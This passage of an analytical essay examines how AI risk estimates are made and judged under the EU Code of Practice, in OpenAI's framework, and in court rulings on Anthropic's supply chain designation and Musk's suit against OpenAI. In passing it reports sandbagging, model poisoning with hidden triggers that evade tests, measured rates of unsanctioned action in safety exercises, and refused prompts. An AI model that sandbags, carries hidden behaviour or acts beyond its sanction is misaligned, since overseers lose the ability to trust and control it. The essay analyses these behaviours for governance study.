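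The exclusion rule could carry over to AI if developers published every route to harm they had considered, and said which ones they had excluded and why. They would struggle to estimate the probabilities, because there is no long record of AI sabotage as there is of volcanic eruptions. A route to harm with a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring in each task would occur about once every ten days, on average, if the model performed ten million tasks a day. A threshold for AI should therefore apply to all of a model's use over a stated period, rather than to each task, and should limit the total probability of everything the developer excludes.

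The rules for reporting uncertainty would be easier to adopt. A developer could report the full range of its results as well as the mean, and explain which sources of uncertainty the range leaves out. It would not be allowed to omit evaluation awareness just because it is hard to measure. It could also check its forecast within weeks of release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4, whereas nobody can check DOE's forecast for the year 500,000.

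Even so, the NRC intended to rely on more than the forecast. DOE would need separate approvals to build the repository, receive waste and close it permanently. It would also have to keep testing whether the site behaved as predicted, and remain able to remove the waste until closure. A company can similarly withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) once it has published them.

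## Estimating risk under the EU Code of Practice

At Yucca Mountain, the government set the dose limit and DOE needed a licence before it could build. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable models set their own limits, decide whether they have met them, and send their reasoning to a regulator at about the time of release. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how to do this. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission describes it as a voluntary tool. Developers who sign it have a recognised way to show they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof.

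The Code's safety chapter covers models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. Signatories must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

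### From tests to an estimate

Before releasing a model, a signatory must go through six steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios for each.
2. Test the model, and work out the routes by which it could cause harm.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
4. Compare the result with acceptance criteria, allowing a safety margin.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards or restrict the release, and assess the risk again.
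6. Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Code requires tests to be accurate under test conditions, reproducible, and a reasonable guide to behaviour elsewhere. Developers can support the last of these by documenting how the test differs from real use. Developers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They must also take steps against sandbagging, and DeepMind's reviewers found that its inability case lacked such steps. Some testing must be open-ended, to catch unexpected behaviour. Testers also need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most risks.

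The Code is much less demanding about the estimate itself. It requires an estimate of probability and severity for every systemic risk, but the estimate can be expressed in words. The Code's own examples include the single word "moderate", a grid entry combining "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Anthropic's "low" would therefore be an acceptable format, and two developers could use the same word for very different probabilities without breaching the Code.

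Developers must also forecast when they will have a model that poses a higher level of risk than any of their existing models. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The AI Office can check these forecasts within a few years, so it could learn which developers tend to misjudge their own models.

### Limits and safety margins

The Code sets no maximum probability of harm. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Developers may use criteria other than tiers for some risks, but not for the four that the Code names.

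METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a measurable tier. A model reaches the tier if it succeeds half the time on hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR offers this as a template and does not claim that it keeps risk acceptably low.

Developers must also explain why their tiers keep the overall risk acceptable, which is hard to do with capability tiers alone. In its imaginary budget, RobotCorp could add the risk from scheming to the risk from mistakes because both were probabilities of the same harm. A hacking tier and a biology tier have no common unit, so to add them, a developer needs to convert each into at least a rough probability.

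The safety margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the tests missed some of the model's abilities.
- Safeguards may fail, or somebody may get round them.

The Code does not say how large the margin should be. Suppose a test puts a model at five hours on METR's scale, with a 95% interval of three to nine hours. The best estimate is below the eight-hour tier, but a developer who uses the top of the interval as its margin must treat the model as having reached the tier and add the tier's safeguards.

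The Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one factor, and some developers can now calculate it. OpenAI would have had to multiply its forecasts for GPT-5.4 by four to cover 19 of the 20 observed rates. A developer with the same record and a limit of 40 bad replies per 100,000 should therefore release only if it forecasts 10 or fewer. No developer has such a record for catastrophes, so the size of the margin depends on the judgement of a company that wants to release its model.

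### The report and its reviewers

In its report to the AI Office, the developer must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, describe its safety margins, and list foreseeable defeaters, the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, even another company's, can also require an update.

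The developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five is very few. If a model misbehaved in 8.2% of runs, as the models in AISI's exercise did overall, the chance that five random runs would show no misbehaviour is

(1 − 0.082)⁵ ≈ 65%.

The developer must also supply any runs that materially affect its understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. But these safeguards depend on the developer recognising which runs matter or the AI Office suspecting that something is missing.

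Developers must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 working days if the developer has provided an interim report and the office thinks it is acting in good faith. The Code does not require the AI Office's approval before release, so customers may already be using a model when the office first finds a flaw in the argument.

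Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. They must be financially and operationally independent of the developer, though the developer chooses them and explains its choice. If the developer searches and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without them but must count their absence as extra uncertainty. After release, the developer must generally give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

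A developer can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and it must have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The weak point is the choice of earlier model. Any model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the earlier model without a full assessment or a positive argument that it is safe, provided that the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

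The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published on 28 May, is partly a public summary of how the company follows the Code. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

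OpenAI describes the tiers in words. For example, a model reaches the second biological and chemical tier if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI says it decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a tier, but the framework does not list those scores, so outsiders can't tell how close a model is to the next tier.

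The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires both tiers and monitoring for this risk. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, since an influence campaign involves many accounts and real audiences. The AI Office is entitled to the full, unredacted version of the framework, which may include the missing tiers.

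OpenAI's safety margin is more concrete. OpenAI treats the result of a one-off capability test as a lower limit on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. Under that approach, an inconclusive test leads to stricter safeguards. However, OpenAI's framework gives this as an example of past caution and leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment". Under the framework, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, whereas the Code generally requires outside evaluators.

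The same document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. In the passage METR quotes, the law requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" matters such as the use of national and international standards. A developer can meet that requirement by describing its approach accurately, whereas the EU Code also requires it to conclude that the risk is acceptable and defend that conclusion.

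### A trial that left both sides without proof

OpenAI's second biological tier depends on how much a model helps a novice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading language models, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

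The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27% with and 12% without, so their forecast for the group with language models was about five times the actual rate. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

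Other results suggest some benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, which fell just short of statistical significance. The group with language models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers pooled the tasks in a Bayesian analysis and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.)

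Suppose that a law bans any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success, and that everyone accepts the pooled estimate. A log-normal curve fitted to its interval gives about a 13% probability that the true multiple is above two. The outcome then depends on who has to prove what:

| Who must prove it | Claim | Standard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Multiple is below 2 | Whole 95% interval | Fails, because the interval reaches 2.62 |
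| Regulator | Multiple is above 2 | Whole 95% interval | Fails, because the interval starts at 0.74 |
| Developer | Multiple is below 2 | More likely than not | Succeeds, at about 87% |
| Regulator | Multiple is above 2 | More likely than not | Fails, at about 13% |

If the law banned any uplift at all, the regulator would win under a "more likely than not" standard, because the analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the models help. The outcome therefore depends on the wording of the claim as much as on the burden and standard of proof.

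The burden of proof also determines who must pay for a better trial. Suppose 6.6% of novices succeed without help. If the models make no difference, a developer would need about 620 people in each group for a 90% chance that the confidence interval rules out a doubling of the success rate. If the models do double the success rate, a regulator would need about 450 in each group for a 90% chance of showing that they help at all. Either trial would take months, and by then developers would probably have released stronger models.

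A developer would struggle to use this trial under the Code even if the numbers were clearer. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The Code requires testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and a determined attacker might practise for longer. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The tasks were also separate and partly simplified, so success in them would not show that someone could run a whole project, which makes it harder for a regulator to claim that the models are dangerous.

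### What a regulator must show before it acts

Under the precautionary principle, EU regulators can sometimes restrict a product before anyone has proved it harmful. The Code invokes this principle for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, which the EU's Court of First Instance decided on 11 September 2002.

In 1998 the Council of the EU banned farmers from feeding animals small amounts of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance to people, and that a group of related drugs would then stop working in patients. The Council imposed the ban although the EU's scientific committee had concluded that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Pfizer, the world's only producer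 of virginiamycin, sued and lost on every point (UNEP 2002).

*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains the standard the court applied. A regulator may act without conclusive evidence of whether a risk is real or how serious it would be, but it may not rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has checked scientifically. It must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, from experts who are excellent, independent and open about their reasoning. The assessment must show, on the best available data, whether the risk exceeds what the regulator considers acceptable for society.

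The regulator may disagree with its scientific advisers, as the Council did, but it must then give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as their opinion. The court left the choice of an acceptable level of risk to political institutions, because scientists have no democratic mandate to make it. Judges overrule the regulator on the science only if it has made a manifest error. In practice, a regulator that has done the scientific work can act on evidence that falls well short of "more likely than not", and the company then has to show that the regulator's conclusion was clearly wrong.

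If the Commission restricted a model because it might help novices make a virus, a court that followed *Pfizer* would probably not call the risk purely hypothetical. Hong and colleagues measured performance in a real laboratory and found signs of a benefit, and the harm could be severe and irreversible. The *Pfizer* court gave weight to irreversibility, noting that antibiotic resistance is almost impossible to undo. The Commission would still have to address the trial's main result openly and explain why evidence about models from 2025 applies to the one it wants to restrict. A restriction based on a scenario in which a model seizes power, with no tests or incidents behind it, would be much more likely to fail. The Code requires developers to produce test results and risk scenarios, which the Commission could use as scientific evidence.

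*Pfizer* protects a regulator that decides to act, but it doesn't mean that others can easily force one to. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* examines cases in which challengers claimed that an EU measure protected people too little. It argues that the court has judged such challenges by quantitative thresholds, and that this approach is legally sound but too narrow for the precautionary principle. Someone asking a court to order action against an AI model might therefore need a number to show that the risk is too high, but the developer's report under the Code may describe the risk only as "unlikely".

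## A court rejects an agency's prediction about an AI supplier

Under *Pfizer*, an EU regulator may act on incomplete evidence but not on conjecture. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a similar limit to the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department had excluded Anthropic from military systems, predicting that the company might sabotage Claude. Lin ruled against the department in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

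The department's prediction was about what Anthropic would do to Claude, rather than what Claude tends to do by itself. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. It had to show that Anthropic was more dangerous than other suppliers.

### How a contract dispute became a security risk

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It justified the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare with a prediction that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably. Judge Lin did not have to decide whether this prediction was correct.

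On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms and threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused. The company refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented.

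Hegseth relied on a law, Section 3252, that covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The department therefore had to predict hostile and probably secret acts, but Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

### The department's case

The department argued that predicting supply chain risks is part of its expertise, so judges should be at their most deferential when they review such a prediction. The argument closely follows the Supreme Court's language in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC*, the nuclear waste case. Courts also generally defer to the government on national security, because judges are badly placed to second-guess military risk assessments.

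The department's technical argument was that nobody can read a model's intentions from its internal workings. A supplier could train a new version to behave normally until some later moment, and the department might install it without noticing. This is a serious concern, because a test of 10,000 prompts would have only about a 1% chance of triggering a hidden instruction that responded to one prompt in a million.

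The department cited Anthropic's restrictions, its criticism in the press and two incidents as reasons to distrust the company in particular. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The department feared that the company might secretly build its moral and policy judgments into a future model, whatever the contract said.

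Supporters of the department thought the judge gave this uncertainty too little weight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. His objection is a good reason to choose another supplier, which the ruling allows, but a weaker reason to expect sabotage.

### Where the prediction lacked evidence

For Anthropic to sabotage a military system through Claude, it would have to want to, have a way of doing it, and get past the department's tests. The department's evidence for each part was thin:

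| What had to be true | The department's support | What Judge Lin found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic might choose to sabotage | Its restrictions, public criticism and questions | No "articulable basis" for suspecting this |
| It could alter a model already in use | An assertion, later dropped | Undisputed evidence that it could not |
| It could poison a new model | AI models are opaque, and suppliers can change them | The same concern applies to many other suppliers |
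| Tests would miss the change | No evidence | The department tests each new model before using it |

The only explanation from the time of the decision was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, wrote in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but didn't explain how.

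Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its staff that the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down once the department has installed it. They said a new version has to replace the old one completely, after the department and outside cloud providers have tested it. The department produced no evidence to contradict this.

The department's prediction then changed. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the department was telling the court that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that the danger was a poisoned new version.

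An agency may correct a mistake, and the department's new claim was more plausible than its old one, but the department had not supported it either. It did not explain why its tests would miss a poisoned model, and did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any malicious changes. Judge Lin accepted that the tests were adequate because nobody had offered evidence against them, so her ruling does not establish that such tests can detect a well-hidden change.

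Better evidence about testing would not have settled the question of motive. In an invented example, an assessor starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a supplier is planning sabotage, and 10% of honest suppliers would argue with the department in public. If 20% of saboteurs would do so, a public argument raises the chance to about 1 in 5,000. But a saboteur has good reason to sign the contract quietly and keep its access. If only 5% of saboteurs would argue publicly, a public argument lowers the chance to about 1 in 20,000.

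Anthropic had stated its strong moral objections openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department could fairly argue that such objections give a company a motive for sabotage that an ordinary supplier lacks, but Judge Lin wrote that it had not explained its "inferential leap" from open disagreement to secret sabotage. Even with "maximum deference", she found no basis for the designation under Section 3252.

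### The State Farm test

American courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The usual test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. A decision fails if the agency did any of the following:

1. It relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider.
2. It entirely ignored an important part of the problem.
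3. It gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence it had.
4. It gave an explanation too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise.

The judge decides whether the agency could reasonably have reached its prediction from the record, not whether the prediction is correct. The challenger bears the burden of persuasion, so Anthropic would have lost if the department had offered a reasonable explanation that the record supported.

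Judge Lin found the department's reasoning implausible because it treated a public argument as a sign of covert sabotage. The judge also found that it contradicted the evidence, which included two years of praise for Claude and an 18-month security review, after which the department had cleared Anthropic to work on top-secret projects. Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern about the company before the dispute.

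The department had also probably ignored an important part of the problem by not considering whether a milder measure would work. Hegseth stated that none was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. For instance, the department could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude. It later argued that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memo.

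Judge Lin did not rule separately on the first item in the list, but her reading of Section 3252 also counts against it. The memo treated Anthropic's contract terms as a supply chain risk in themselves, whereas she held that the law covers hidden attacks.

She also concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In February Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security. An agency can want a particular result and still make a sound prediction, but this agency's actions suggested that it did not believe its own prediction.

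Judges can defer to an agency's expertise only when the agency has used it. Michael's memo contained no analysis comparable to the nuclear regulator's in *Baltimore Gas*.

### The other grounds for the ruling

The department also lost on grounds that had little or nothing to do with the quality of its prediction:

| Ground | What Judge Lin found | How the prediction mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The government had to show it would have acted anyway, and failed |
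| Due process | Anthropic had no notice or chance to respond beforehand | A response could have corrected the mistake about access |
| Required procedure | There was no reasoned finding on milder measures, and the wrong official assessed the risk | It did not matter |
| Ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Hegseth had no legal power to order it | It did not matter |

On the free speech claim, Anthropic first had to show that its criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same steps without the criticism. Under the State Farm test, Anthropic bore the burden of proof throughout, so weak evidence of a security risk hurt the government more on the free speech claim.

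Better evidence would not have justified all the measures, because no prediction of sabotage could have given Hegseth the power to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. But the findings about the prediction affected the remedy. In earlier cases with only procedural errors, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had sent similar designations back to the agency without cancelling them. Judge Lin cancelled this one partly because it also violated the substantive requirements of Section 3252.

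### What record might have been enough

Judge Lin did not list the evidence that would have satisfied her, but her objections suggest what a stronger record would contain:

- Evidence about intent, such as an attempt to interfere with a military system, a plan to do so, or a hidden change in an earlier model.
- A technical account of how a poisoned model could pass the department's tests. The department could have planted hidden instructions in copies of a model and measured how often its testers found them.
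- Reasons to think Anthropic was more dangerous than other AI suppliers.
- An explanation of why milder measures, such as longer tests or keeping the existing version, would not be enough.

The official named in the department's rules would have had to assess the risk before Hegseth decided. Without an emergency, Anthropic should also have had a chance to reply.

The department would not have to prove that sabotage was more likely than not. An "articulable basis" is a reason that someone can state and a court can examine, and Judge Lin attached no probability to it. If the department had credible evidence of a 1 in 1,000 chance that a supplier would disable a weapon, a court would probably let it decide that this risk was too high. Courts can more easily justify deferring to the department on how much risk the military should accept than on an unsupported factual claim.

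### Another court accepts an easier prediction

The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, Section 4713, and Anthropic could challenge that designation only in a separate case before the D.C. Circuit. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

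The wording of the second law made the prediction much easier to support. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, will "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The department could therefore rely on restrictions that Anthropic openly defended, and did not need to predict secret sabotage.

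According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after installation, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited past refusals by the model, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

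The two courts can both be right about supply chain risk, because they applied different definitions. Their conclusions on free speech and due process are harder to reconcile, since the D.C. Circuit rejected both claims on largely the same facts.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse listed it as ongoing in November. In the California case, the government appealed Judge Lin's temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reports that the California court has issued a permanent injunction and that nothing further has happened there. The Section 4713 designation remains in force, so Anthropic's victory in California has not reopened military contracts to it.

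### Predictions from a model's measured behaviour

Judge Lin's ruling leaves open how a court would treat a regulator that predicts harm from a model's test results. The department had no failure rate for Claude and did not claim that the model would attack anyone on its own. The D.C. Circuit came slightly closer to this question when it counted past refusals as evidence, although a few refusals don't amount to a measured rate.

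A regulator that relied on AISI's exercise would be in a stronger position, because a court could examine Mythos 5's 21% rate of unsanctioned action as a reason for concern. The regulator would still have to explain why the exercise predicts behaviour in the setting it wants to regulate, and why better safeguards would not be enough.

It would also need a law that covers the danger. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and a developer does not obviously count as one when its model misbehaves against its wishes. Section 4713 might apply more broadly, since the D.C. Circuit treated training as a form of manipulation, but the judges were considering limits that Anthropic had chosen to build in. They did not decide whether a developer manipulates a product when training produces behaviour the developer never intended.

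## A court limits an expert's forecast of AI catastrophe

Judge Lin reviewed a prediction that a government department had already acted on. In a jury trial, the judge must first decide whether the jurors may hear a prediction at all. On 25 March 2026, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, another judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled on a forecast of AI catastrophe. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell to testify about the risks of AI, but not that they could become catastrophic.

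Russell was a witness for Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, claiming they had betrayed its charitable purpose by pursuing profit. The dangers of AI were relevant because they were part of the reason for founding OpenAI as a charity, but none of Musk's claims depended on how likely a catastrophe was.

### Why the judge excluded one opinion

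Russell offered four opinions, and OpenAI asked the judge to exclude them all:

| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted | Russell was qualified, and the point was relevant to Musk's case |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks | Admitted | The same |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks | Admitted | His experience, and evidence of massive private investment |
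| If the risks are not adequately addressed, they could become catastrophic | Excluded | He cited extinction probabilities that he did not adopt |

(Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks.)

OpenAI called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" in its motion. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* points out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The judge did not doubt Russell's expertise, since he had studied AI for nearly fifty years. She also didn't think he needed to have examined OpenAI's own safety practices.

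She objected to the fourth opinion because of where its numbers came from. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed at a hearing that Russell did not adopt them as his own opinion. An expert may not be merely a "conduit or transmitter" for hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The other side cannot question the person who made it.

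The judge also relied on Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets her exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. She found that it did, "to the extent" that the opinion relied on unsupported assertions of such probabilities. OpenAI's lawyer had argued at the hearing that jurors might worry about themselves and their families. According to Local News Matters, he attributed to Russell an estimate of 1% to 3% a year for ten years, which comes to about 10% to 26% in total. Musk's lawyers replied that they cited industry leaders' estimates only to support the view that a risk existed. This did not solve the problem, because estimates that nobody in court would defend were poor support even for that view.

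Under Rule 703, experts may rely on hearsay if specialists in their field would reasonably do so, though the rule strictly limits how much of it they may disclose to the jury. Russell might have had a better chance if he had analysed the published estimates, explained which he trusted and why, and defended a range of his own.

The judge therefore did not rule that every forecast of AI catastrophe is inadmissible. It isn't entirely clear why the order excluded the whole opinion instead of only the numbers, since Russell's summary contained no numbers. But without numbers, the claim that risks "could become potentially catastrophic" is so hedged that almost no evidence could contradict it, and it would have added little to his admitted opinion about substantial risks. A trial judge's order also does not bind other courts.

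### The estimate of 50 to 75 percent

In the same order, the judge allowed an estimate by Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk's contributions. This estimate was also hard to verify, because nobody can rerun the company's history without Musk.

Wazzan based the range on Musk's share of the money given to OpenAI before he left in 2018, the stake proposed for him in a 2017 plan for a for-profit company, his stake in his later company xAI, and his non-monetary contributions. Wazzan's report explained why each factor was relevant and how together they led to the range. He also had experience funding technology start-ups. OpenAI objected that this was not an accepted method and that he had picked convenient factors. The judge answered that valuing start-ups is unusual and that the facts of the case were fairly novel. She wrote that the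 charge of cherry-picking affected how much weight the jury should give the estimate, not whether the jury could hear it.

This standard was not strict. The top of Wazzan's range is one and a half times the bottom, and he had no record of similar estimates that had proved accurate. But he presented the estimate as his own and showed how he reached it, so OpenAI's lawyers could challenge every step in front of the jury. The jury might also have needed such a figure to decide on an award, but it did not need a probability of extinction.

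### What the jury heard

The judge was stricter at the trial. On 30 April she told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo protested that these were real risks and that many experts agreed. She replied that there were risks, but "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

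Russell then told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who had spiralled into psychosis, AP reported. He also said that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage. Musk, who was not an expert witness, went further, testifying that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the next year and could "kill everyone". A witness may describe his fears to explain why he founded an organisation without having to prove that they are justified. The jurors therefore heard the most alarming forecast from Musk, who had a stake in the case, rather than from Russell.

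The forecast did not affect the outcome. On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims (KUCB, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal, but the judge suggested this would be difficult because whether Musk sued too late was a question of fact (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

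### Rule 702, Daubert and Joiner

American federal judges decide whether to admit an expert's opinion under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. In the version that Trial Magazine (2025) reproduces, the expert must be qualified, and the party offering the opinion must show that it is more likely than not that:

1. the expert's knowledge will help the jury (or a judge sitting without one);
2. the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
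3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The "more likely than not" standard applies to these four conditions, not to the event the expert predicts, so an expert can testify to a 1 in 1,000 risk if the method behind that figure is probably reliable.

The judges' committee responsible for the evidence rules had this standard of proof written into Rule 702 in December 2023 because many courts had been leaving doubts about an expert's basis or method for the jury to weigh (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The judge's ruling is defensible because she examined Wazzan's reasons and found them adequate before treating cherry-picking as a matter of weight, though a critic could say she made the same mistake as those courts.

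The Supreme Court had explained how to judge a scientific method in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. It said judges should consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The Court meant these factors as a flexible guide, so a method can pass without meeting all of them.

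A sound method can still produce an unsupported conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. The electrician was an adult with a much smaller exposure and a different kind of cancer. The Supreme Court held that a judge doesn't have to accept a connection just because an expert asserts it, and may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

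*Joiner* also requires appeal courts to uphold the trial judge's decision unless it was an abuse of discretion. Two judges could therefore make opposite decisions about the same AI forecast, and an appeal court might uphold both.

### One forecast, stated in two ways

In a hypothetical case, a hospital plans to let a coding agent maintain its software. A clinic that shares the hospital's network sues to stop the plan because it fears the agent will break into the clinic's computers. The clinic's expert testifies that there is an 18% chance of this happening within a year.

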